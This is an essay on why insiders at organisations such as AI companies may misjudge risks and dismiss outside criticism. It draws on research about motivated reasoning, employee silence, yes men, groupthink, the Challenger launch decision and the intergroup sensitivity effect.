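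Owning shares also gives her a reason to persuade people, because the share price depends on what investors and customers think of the company. The findings about debaters may therefore apply to her even if her job involves no selling.

Owning shares should distort her view of some risks more than others. It gives her a reason to anticipate a product recall, which would hurt shareholders, but no reason to anticipate harm that falls only on strangers and never affects the company. This difference is part of the dispute over whether an AI company's safety staff should hold its shares.

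Experiments on financial advice come close to testing the effect on belief. Schwardmann and colleagues summarise one with 900 participants, in which advisers learned which of two assets would earn them a commission either before or after they reviewed the assets. Those who learned before the review were 34 percentage points more likely to believe that their client would prefer the asset that paid the commission. In a smaller experiment, advisers who had earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it themselves than advisers who had not. The second result is stronger evidence of an effect on belief, because these advisers were spending their own money.

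The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research that found financial advisers privately invested in the underperforming funds they earned commission for selling. They also cite a study of the 2007–8 financial crisis, which found that mortgage providers' sales staff did worse with their own property investments than other people in the industry, and worse than non-specialists. These personal investments suggest that they believed in what they were selling. But they were not assigned to their jobs at random, and people who already believed house prices would rise may have been keener to sell mortgages.

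In a study of squatters, some received legal title to their land in a way that was close to random, and they came to hold more favourable views of markets. This is good evidence that ownership can change a person's general outlook, but it doesn't show how owners interpret bad news about what they own.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz have written two working papers that bear more closely on ordinary employees, one on equity pay at Google and another on how share-price movements affect effort and decisions at work. A rising share price is also good news about the company, so employees who become more optimistic after a rise may be responding to the news rather than to their new wealth. Comparing colleagues who own different amounts of stock on the same day would help separate the two, since they all see the same price.

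### Hours in a laboratory and years in a job

A defender of insiders can reply that these roles lasted an afternoon, while an employee spends years finding out whether her company's products work, whether its managers keep their promises and whether last year's fears came true. By this argument, she should eventually correct any mistaken beliefs.

Experience seems to help a little. Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. The experienced debaters had chosen to keep debating, so experience may not explain the difference. In Google's internal forecasting markets, new hires were especially optimistic, which fits the idea that time in the job reduces optimism.

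Earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers as well as students, according to Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students acting as counsel in a simulated injury case. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Autor warns that these negotiators may have answered the survey strategically. They also had not been randomly assigned to their sides.

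Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience will correct the bias. To notice it, a litigant would have to go to trial many times and keep receiving less than she expected, and even then she could blame unfair judges. People may also misremember their experience. Schwardmann and colleagues mention a study of managers who misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

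Staying in a job for years might even strengthen the effect of the role. Before the debates, the debaters' factual beliefs also differed by 4.6 points according to their politics. By the end that difference had fallen to 1.4, while the difference between the assigned sides had barely changed. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep arguing for their side, and many of the debaters had spent the hour arguing against their own politics. Debaters also switch sides between rounds, whereas an employee may spend five years on the same side, among friends who are on it too. The effect of that is still unknown.

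How much she learns in those years depends on what she is trying to judge. She will soon discover whether projects finish on time, because several finish every year. She will learn less about the risk of serious accidents, because they are rare. Suppose the true chance of one is 5 per cent a year, and she begins by thinking 5 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely. She then has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no accident in her first five years. If she sees none, she should think it 55 per cent likely that the lower figure is right. Her view is now slightly further from the truth, even though she has reasoned correctly from everything that happened. Near misses are more common than accidents, so she would learn faster from them, as long as she hears about them.

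## What information fails to reach people inside?

An engineer can't learn from a near miss if the colleague who saw it keeps quiet. The first person to see evidence of danger is often fairly junior, such as a technician running a test. The people who could delay a launch are several levels higher, so everyone in between has to pass the news up.

### The reluctance to pass on bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when they had no part in causing it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude several explanations, including the messenger's relationship with the recipient and the obvious one, that messengers expect to suffer for bringing bad news.

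*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The postcards carried good or bad news for the recipient, and the news was either important or trivial. The people who found them had never met the recipient and had no boss to fear. In every city except Madrid, they still sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the news was important.

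Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news, which is known as the MUM effect. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 165 women each gave good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger. The effect appeared with both, and the results suggested that the women were mainly concerned about how they would look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, pointed instead to a private fear of upsetting the recipient. An anonymous reporting line should help people who worry about how they will look, but may do little for those who fear upsetting the recipient.

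People are even more reluctant to pass on bad news when the listener is their boss. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to their superiors. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor seemed to do this most, though the evidence is inconsistent.

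### Why employees stay silent

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that silence can spread through a whole organisation. Employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and after a while few people test whether they're right.

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree about how they decided whether to raise concerns at work. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their boss about an issue they thought important, and only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns. They most often avoided discussing the poor performance of a colleague or boss (mentioned by 37.5 per cent) and problems with how the organisation worked (35 per cent). One man at a non-profit said that staff generally didn't tell the project directors about holes in the research process.

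More of them worried about being labelled a "troublemaker" or something similar (30 per cent) or damaging relationships they depended on (27.5 per cent) than about losing their job or a promotion (22.5 per cent). A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. Being labelled also harms a person's work, because people stop sharing information with a colleague they regard as a complainer. A rule against sacking whistleblowers would not address most of these reasons for staying silent.

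The interviewees had volunteered for a study about raising problems with superiors, which may have attracted people with a grievance. They counted as having stayed silent even if they had done so only once, and most of the issues had nothing to do with danger. But the interviewees were not unusual in finding their workplaces unwelcoming to criticism. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

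Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. If five people know about a fault and have all watched the same colleague suffer for speaking up, they may well all stay silent, even though a manager might assume that one of them is bound to mention it.

### Telling the boss what she already thinks

An employee who does speak up may still adjust what he reports. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a reasonable attempt to make people work hard can cause this. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best setting for part of a design, and hires an employee to produce a better one. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be, but nobody will ever find out the true figure,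 so she can only compare his estimate with hers and pay him more when they are close.

If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to investigate carefully and report what he finds, since both estimates ought to be near the truth. Once he can guess her estimate, he has a reason to move his report towards it. Suppose he puts the risk of a failure at 10 per cent and guesses that she puts it at about 2 per cent. He will earn more by reporting 3 per cent than 10, and she will take his report as confirmation. He may also spend his time finding out what she thinks instead of studying the design. This problem should be worse for rare disasters, because a firm can seldom check an estimate of their probability against what happens.

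Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay so that workers have more reason to be honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract could get workers both to work hard and to report honestly. Nyman and Cummins used another model, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, to show that competition between employees can also turn them into yes men.

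Hanson objects that the model gets bosses wrong. A boss who wanted an independent estimate would hide her opinion until the report was in, but bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that these bosses' own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing where they had worked, and guessed that this was typical of engineering.

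Prendergast's employee misreports his estimate but still believes it. If an outsider could ask him in private, he would say 10 per cent.

### Facts spread across teams

Sometimes everyone reports honestly and the danger still goes unnoticed. Suppose each of the three teams in the earlier example has an 80 per cent chance of passing its fact to somebody who could combine all three. If those chances are independent, all three facts arrive only 51 per cent of the time. Each team has little reason to follow up, because its own fact looks harmless. An AI company that divides its staff into compartments to protect its secrets makes this failure more likely.

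### When people deny news that has reached them

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled a different problem, in which everyone in a group receives the same bad news and each person can either accept it or put it out of her mind.

Individuals certainly discount or avoid some bad news. Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how they ranked in intelligence or looks. They changed their beliefs too little after bad news and came much closer to the correct adjustment after good news. A significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. Investors also check their portfolios online far more often on days when the market is up.

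People in the model feel hope or dread about what they expect to happen. Denying bad news preserves a person's hope, but it also leads her to continue a project she ought to drop. Whether denial leaves her better off depends on what her colleagues do.

Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If everyone carries on, each person gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it is unsound. Half of that loss comes from her own decision and half from her colleagues'. Carrying on also takes effort, which lowers each person's payoff by 2. Looking forward to a gain adds 0.6 times its size to her payoff, and dreading a loss subtracts 0.6 times its size. Then everyone learns that the project is unsound.

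If her colleagues accept the news, they stop work and do her no harm. If she denied it, she could hope for a gain of 10, and that hope would be worth 6 to her. But carrying on would take 2 in effort and bring losses of 5, a total of 7, so she accepts the news.

If her colleagues deny the news, they carry on, and she will lose 5 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she dreads that loss, which makes her feel worse by 3. If she denies it, she feels hope worth 4.8. This is less than 6 because she knows that people in this group suppress bad news, so she still allows a 10 per cent chance that the project is unsound. Denial therefore makes her feel better by 7.8 in total, which is more than the 7 she loses by denying the news, so she denies it too.

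The same group of people with the same bad news can either all face it or all deny it, even if each of them would have faced it when working alone and bearing the whole loss. Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. Denial spreads when the deniers' mistakes hurt their colleagues, because those mistakes make the truth harder to bear. His examples include the high-risk strategies of Enron and Lehman Brothers. Denial limits itself when carrying on helps colleagues even in bad times, because other people's optimism then makes the truth easier to bear. This applies to bank staff who issue ordinary mortgages, for example, since the loans usually stay profitable in a mild recession.

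The theory predicts more denial where colleagues' fates are closely tied and leaving is hard. Enron's employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, though they could have at almost any time. Equity may therefore distort an employee's beliefs in a second way, because she loses more money when her colleagues make mistakes. The theory also predicts that denial spreads more from leaders to subordinates than from subordinates to leaders. Subordinates can lose their jobs because of a leader's mistakes, while a subordinate's mistakes do the leader much less harm. These subordinates come to believe what their leader believes, unlike Prendergast's yes man, who only reports it.

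Once everyone has committed themselves, a dissenter can only spoil their hopes, so they refuse to listen. They would have done better to agree in advance to protect dissenters, because people gain little from denying news that will soon resurface. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. His support came from experiments on individuals, studies of the financial crisis, case studies and official inquiries.

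### What silence is worth

If bad news has to pass through four levels of an organisation, and each level passes on 80 per cent of what it receives, only 41 per cent reaches the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). More than half of the bad news is lost, even though people at every level could fairly describe themselves as open.

A manager at the top thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of trouble, and then she hears nothing. Out of 100 such situations, 20 would involve trouble, and she would be told of 8 of them. She would hear nothing in the other 92, and 12 of those would involve trouble. She should therefore still put the chance of trouble at 12 in 92, or about 13 per cent, and not at zero, as she would if she took silence to mean safety.

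The manager who remembers the filter isn't biased. Over many projects, she is certain of trouble in 8 per cent of cases and puts the chance of it at 13 per cent in the rest, so her estimates average out at the true rate of 20 per cent. The manager who forgets the filter averages only 8 per cent. Bénabou uses the same calculation for people who may have suppressed bad news themselves, and adds a number between 0 and 1 for how far they allow for that possibility. With a value of one half, the manager would put the chance of trouble at about 7 per cent in the cases where she isn't certain of it.

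| Levels the news must pass | Bad news that reaches the top | Chance of trouble after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 8% |
| 4 | 41% | 13% |
| 8 | 17% | 17% |

Remembering that reports are filtered doesn't tell the manager what was left out. If she will approve a launch only when the risk is under 10 per cent, hearing no warning from four levels down can never be enough for her to approve it. She could ask the people one level above the technicians. If they reported no problems, her estimate of the risk would fall to 5 per cent. Some firms have also tried to bypass the hierarchy with internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes.

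She could also rely on several chains of command. If five chains of four levels each filtered news independently, silence from all five would lower the chance of trouble to below 2 per cent. But if the same fear silences all five, the chance stays at 13 per cent. The interviews about employee silence suggest that shared fear is common.

In this example, each level either passes on the news or blocks it, and nobody raises a false alarm. In real organisations, news often gets through in a weaker form.

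### What NASA's managers did not hear

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that NASA would very probably not have launched that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

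NASA's readiness reviews had four levels. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified them at the lowest level. Above it were project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and finally Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed to seal, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's reviews was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

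On the day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past a seal on that flight. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal the joint too slowly. Two Marshall managers understood the first call about this differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

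In a longer teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the engineers' interpretation of their data. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. He testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a flight was safe, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried and failed to prove that it was unsafe.

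When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later explained that he had already made his case and that the decision belonged to management. At five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone now agreed. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich late the night before about rough seas, which might stop ships recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. The Commission noted with concern that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

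The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, described a wider gap in his appendix to its report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He thought the managers might be exaggerating to protect their funding, or might sincerely believe the figure, which would imply an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers.

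NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer. But the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last could hardly have shown whose estimate was right. Even with a risk of 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of completing 24 without a loss is 79 per cent.

### Did the engineers accept the damage too?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had together come to accept the damage over several years. The design allowed for no O-ring erosion. When erosion first appeared, engineers analysed it and judged that the joint still had enough margin to fly. The next review started from that judgement, so slightly worse damage looked like only a small change. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account,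 the managers followed NASA's rules, and the fatal decision was consistent with many earlier ones that the engineers had supported.

Much of the Commission's evidence fits Vaughan's account. Boisjoly testified that one of his charts set out the reasons for continuing to fly, and that some test results had reassured him about launches in normal conditions. Thiokol's certificate for the flight, signed 19 days before it, did not mention the O-rings. Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded rings, as long as the joint passed a leak check. Even Mulloy's call to Aldrich supports Vaughan. The rough seas he reported breached a written launch guideline, whereas no written rule covered the temperature of the joint. If Mulloy had been hiding problems to protect the launch date, he would probably not have volunteered another reason to delay.

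The engineers' evidence that night was also weak. Gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F as well, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. Thiokol's managers took comfort from tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it. Feynman criticised this kind of reasoning in his appendix. He argued that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

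Other facts favour the view that information failed to get through. The engineers had accepted erosion at temperatures they knew, but not a launch far below them, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Some of the engineers who tested the joint in 1985 had put their growing concern and frustration in writing, but Aldrich's office was outside their line of reporting. The Commission also found that NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable, and had played down the growing problems in management briefings. These findings are hard to explain if the engineers and managers had come to accept the damage together. Lucas's claim that he would have objected is weaker evidence, since he made it after the accident.

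Each account explains some people's behaviour better than others'. Aldrich and Moore lacked the facts, but Mulloy had them and testified that he did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference because he considered the issue resolved at his own level. Normalisation can therefore cause filtering, since people seldom report what no longer worries them. With a direct line to Aldrich, Boisjoly could have passed on his objection that night, but Mulloy would still not have given a warning because he saw no need for one.

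## How do insiders respond to criticism from outside?

A journalist can publish a warning that reaches the chief executive without passing through layers of management, but she may still dismiss it. Counting rejections can't show whether insiders dismiss too much criticism, so psychologists have kept the criticism the same and changed who makes it. If people accept a complaint from a colleague but reject the same complaint from a stranger, they are responding to more than its content.

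### The same criticism from two speakers

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments on how people respond when members and outsiders criticise their group. Australians were more defensive when a foreigner criticised Australia than when another Australian did, and they thought the Australian's criticism was more constructive. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

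Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether the Australians were defensive for a good reason, that most foreigners know less about Australia. Varying how much experience the foreign critics had of the country made no difference. In a University of Queensland news item (2004), Hornsey said that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. The Australians' reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive, not on how experienced they thought the critic was.

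Good arguments may not help much either. Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, cite an experiment in which people still resisted outsiders who made high-quality arguments. A critic who spends a year studying an AI company should make fewer mistakes, but she can't count on the staff giving her credit for that work.

### Do people reject the criticism or the critic?

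Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (2019), measured what people do after hearing criticism as well as what they say about it. In the first of five experiments, 118 students at the University of Wyoming read a comment that the university's students lacked culture and diversity. Half read that the comment came from a fellow student, and half that it came from a student at a rival university in Colorado. They then had five minutes to divide as they liked between replying to the comment and solving anagrams.

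Students who thought the critic came from Colorado spent 129 seconds on their reply and solved 3.7 anagrams, while the other students spent 90 seconds and solved 5.2. Twenty-one per cent of those who thought the critic came from Colorado attacked the critic personally, compared with 3 per cent of the others, but they disagreed with the comment no more than the others did.

In the second experiment, 153 students at a German university read a comment describing Europeans as old-fashioned and arrogant. If they thought an American had written it, they considered it much less constructive (by 1.38 standard deviations) and agreed with it somewhat less (by 0.41). In the third experiment, Thürmer and colleagues gave students a lottery ticket for each anagram they solved. The students now spent about the same time replying to either critic, which suggests that people can control the urge to argue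 when they would lose something by arguing.

The researchers also tried letting some students write about a value that mattered to their group before they read the comment. Those students no longer spent extra time rebutting the outsider, although this result was clear in only one of the two experiments that tested it. The exercise did not make them agree with the outsider any more. Across all five experiments, the students who had not done the exercise differed in these ways according to who had criticised them:

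| Response to an outsider, compared with a member | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks on the critic | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Fewer anagrams solved | 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| More time spent replying | 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| Less agreement with the criticism | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| More attacks on the critic's group | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

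People do reject criticism more when it comes from an outsider, but the stronger effect is that they dislike the speaker more. A difference of 0.22 is small. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the outsider's version would be more sceptical about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The gap may be small partly because the students tended to reject the comment even when a group member made it, which left little room for an outsider to be less persuasive.

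People may even pay to act on this dislike. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) reports further experiments, with 787 participants in total, in which people spent more money to punish an outside critic than an inside one.

### Loyalty or manners?

The usual explanation is that people take pride in their group and defend it as they would defend themselves. Song, Zuo and Wen (2020) found support for this in China, where people who identified strongly with their group reacted worse to criticism from outsiders, while the pattern was unclear among those who identified weakly. If this is right, the employees who care most about their company's mission should find outside criticism hardest to take.

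But people also disapprove of outside critics when their own group is not the target. Thürmer and colleagues cite work by Sutton, Elder and Douglas that attributes this to a social convention against criticising other people's groups. In *Rules of engagement*, Adelman and Verkuyten (2020) found the same preference for internal critics in three experiments on the European refugee debate. Participants even rated members of their own group lower for criticising another group. They thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert.

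Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, compared the two situations. They pointed out that most of the classic experiments had too few participants and relied on self-reports. In a larger, preregistered experiment, they found the effect again, and it was larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication of the original finding.

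The bystanders had no group to defend, so loyalty can't be the whole explanation for a cold reception to outside criticism. An employee who reacts coldly isn't necessarily biased. Regulators, investors and newspaper readers may also judge a critic more harshly for attacking a company she doesn't belong to.

### Criticism at work

Liang and colleagues adapted the experiment to a workplace setting. Their participants imagined that they had worked for five years at a retailer, Sun Group, which had just bought a smaller firm, Moon Group, and brought some of its staff into the same office. In the scenario, a colleague called Alex complained about the workplace culture during a coffee break and said the leadership could be better. Half the participants read that Alex came from Sun, and half that Alex came from Moon.

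The 452 participants rated how irritating, insulting and so on they found the criticism on a five-point scale. The average was 3.5 when it came from Moon's Alex and 2.7 when it came from Sun's Alex, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 587 participants, the difference was only 0.28 standard deviations. Half of these participants read that Sun's chief executive had urged staff to be open to fresh perspectives from Moon. Reading this had no detectable effect on how they received Alex's criticism.

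Participants in the first experiment had rated Moon's Alex as very much a member of their organisation, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for Sun's, so a small difference in belonging was apparently enough to affect how they responded. Liang and colleagues also cite a study in which newcomers who criticised their organisation met more resistance than long-serving colleagues, because people doubted that the newcomers were attached to it. If so, a recent hire may notice what her colleagues take for granted but meet resistance when she mentions it because she is new.

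There are reasons for some caution about these results. The participants were strangers responding online to an invented office, and Liang and colleagues left out an earlier, inconclusive experiment in which many people had misunderstood the scenario. They also did not ask whether Alex was right. Moon's Alex had only just arrived, so participants could reasonably have thought Alex knew less about Sun. Criticising a culture is also closer to an insult than reporting that a safety test doesn't work.

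Long-serving members can also lose their advantage by criticising the group in public. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders than in front of other members. An engineer who resigns and talks to a newspaper might therefore get a worse hearing from her former colleagues than if she had made the same points in a meeting.

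### Why secrets make people stop listening

Insiders can also stop listening without feeling attacked. In *Secrets*, his memoir of the Vietnam War, Daniel Ellsberg describes a warning he gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968. Ellsberg had analysed the war for the Pentagon and the research organisation RAND. Kissinger was about to enter the government and receive perhaps 15 or 20 clearances above top secret, and Ellsberg wanted to prepare him for how they would affect him.

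According to the passage in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), Kissinger would first feel exhilarated. Then he would feel a fool for having written about these subjects for years without this information. After about two weeks of that, he would forget that he had ever lacked it and would think everybody without it was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong and leave out a great deal.

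In the meantime he would struggle to learn from anyone without the clearances, because he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this exercise is so torturous that people give it up and stop listening. Keeping secrets makes the problem worse, because an official who has to mislead his visitors starts to think about what he wants them to believe instead of whether they might be right. Ellsberg had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

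Kissinger listened soberly. But Ellsberg later recalled that when he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam up to 1968, Kissinger asked whether the administration really had anything to learn from it, since it now made policy very differently. The officials in that history had held clearances, so secrecy alone can't explain his lack of interest.

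Ellsberg's timetable is one man's testimony and no experiment supports it, but it would matter in a fast-growing company. According to leogao, OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, about half its employees have been there for less than a year and three quarters for less than two, even if nobody leaves. If Ellsberg's timetable applied to them, most would know enough to look down on outsiders but would not yet have learned the limits of what they know.

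Kissinger's question is hard to answer because the insider has to imagine another person's whole view of the world. It is easier to ask which step of the visitor's argument the secret contradicts. Suppose an insider and a critic both start by putting the risk of an accident at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The insider has seen secret test results that halve the odds, so he says 5 per cent. The critic has found a design flaw that triples them, so she says 25 per cent. If the test results have no bearing on the flaw, he should use both pieces of evidence, which gives odds of 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. On a logarithmic scale of odds, that is more than half the way from his estimate to hers, although he knows something important that she doesn't. If the results show that the company has already fixed the flaw, he can ignore her argument and stay at 5 per cent.

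### Teams that stop talking to outsiders

Engineers call a team's belief that nobody else could teach it anything "not invented here" syndrome. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied it in 50 project teams at a large American company's research laboratory. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about work. Managers used a seven-point scale to rate the performance of each project they knew.

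Teams whose members had averaged less than 18 months on the project scored 4.3. Those averaging between 18 months and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those averaging longer scored 4.1. None of the ten longest-standing teams was among the laboratory's best. Among teams averaging at least two and a half years together, the longer-standing ones talked less to professionals outside the company, such as academics and consultants. The age of the team mattered more than the age of its members, and Katz and Allen saw no clear trend among individual engineers. So a team that has been together for years may need new members, though experience doesn't necessarily make an engineer closed-minded.

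The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline mainly to reduced communication. Katz and Allen had expected long-standing teams to shut outsiders out and rely more on one another, but members also talked less among themselves. That looks more like routine than like a group defending itself. Engineers were also not assigned to teams at random, so managers may have moved the best ones to new projects and left the others where they were.

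Development teams, which turn known technology into products, did not perform worse when their members had less contact with outside professionals, a result that favours the defenders of insiders. Katz and Allen explain that these teams usually rely on a "gatekeeper", a member who follows outside work and tells the others about it. An engineer who never reads her company's critics may be doing nothing wrong if a colleague reads them for her. But the team does need someone in that role, and none of the five development teams that had been together for five years or more had a gatekeeper.

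### When is it reasonable to ignore a critic?

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000 criticisms in a year, of which 20 are both correct and new to the staff, and an engineer needs one day to investigate each properly. Investigating them all would take 1,000 days, or 50 for each useful criticism, and the engineers could have used that time to make the product safer. An employee who says that nearly all outside criticism is a waste of her time would be right, because 98 per cent of it is either wrong or already known to the staff.

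Whether she should ignore it depends on how much the other 2 per cent matters. Fifty days is too long to spend finding a mistake in the company's documentation, but not too long to spend finding a fault that could kill people. She can also reduce the time by having someone read each criticism for ten minutes before deciding whether to investigate it. Suppose this lets through nine tenths of the useful criticisms and a fifth of the rest. The readings take about 21 working days and leave 214 criticisms to investigate, 18 of them useful. The company then spends about 13 days for each useful criticism it finds, but misses two others.

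Considering the speaker's position can be a sensible part of that first reading. An employee who criticises her own company risks her colleagues' goodwill, so she probably believes what she says. A competitor who makes the same criticism doesn't take that risk and may gain customers. Someone who trusts the employee more is therefore not necessarily biased, and such trust may explain some of the difference in agreement that Thürmer and colleagues found.

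A critic's motives matter only when the listener has to take the critic's word for something. If a competitor claims to have heard that a company's staff skipped a safety test, it is reasonable to wonder why he is saying so. But if he argues that the test can't detect a model that behaves well only when tested, the staff can check the argument themselves, and his motives don't affect whether it is correct.

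Scarce attention also fails to explain what the students in Wyoming did. People who want to save time should spend less of it on a critic they consider unreliable, but the students spent 43 per cent more time on the outsider than on the fellow student. Scarce attention better explains the officials Ellsberg described, who stopped listening because it was too much work. Long rebuttals and silence can therefore both be warning signs. Staff are probably being defensive if they write long rebuttals that dwell on the critic's character. If they never mention critics, they may be too sure of their private information, or they may have been right to ignore weak criticism.

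### Telling justified dismissal from defensiveness

An insider who has dismissed a criticism for good reasons should be able to state it so accurately that the critic accepts the summary. If the critic will never be satisfied, a neutral third person can judge the summary instead. An insider who has heard only "they want to shut us down" has not yet considered the argument. This test is a useful minimum, but passing it proves little by itself. The debaters in the earlier experiment could name more of the other side's arguments after an hour of listening, but their beliefs hardly changed.

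An insider who rejects outside criticism should be able to say which step of the argument is wrong. If she says the critics don't understand how the organisation works, she should explain what they have misunderstood and why it changes the conclusion. If the reason is confidential, she can explain it to someone who has access to the information but no stake in the decision. Otherwise nobody can tell whether she has confidential information that settles the question or only a vague sense that she knows more.

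Her third task is to say what evidence would change her mind, preferably in writing and before the evidence arrives. It has to be evidence that she could see in time. For example, she could say that she would delay the launch if more than two of the next 100 tests failed. Waiting for an accident would be too late, and proof of danger may not be available beforehand. Thiokol's engineers could not supply it on the night before Challenger's launch. If three tests then fail and she finds a reason not to count one of them, her colleagues will at least be able to see that she has done so.

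Staff can also be justified in dismissing a criticism unread when it repeats a point they have already answered. An engineer doesn't have to meet these conditions again for every letter, as long as somebody met them for the original argument and the new letter really does repeat it.

These checks apply to one argument at a time. To test its general habits, a company can use the psychologists' method of showing staff the same criticism attributed to different people. If staff rate it higher when they think a colleague wrote it, they are partly judging the author. That may be reasonable if the criticism relies on the author's word.

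The company can also investigate a random sample of the criticisms it has dismissed. If all 50 in a sample are worthless, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of all the dismissed criticisms had any value. That would support the employee who says she is wasting her time, at least for minor problems. If five of the 50 are correct, about a tenth of what the company ignores is probably worth reading. People who did not do the original sorting have to check the sample, since anyone who dismissed a criticism once has a reason to dismiss it again.

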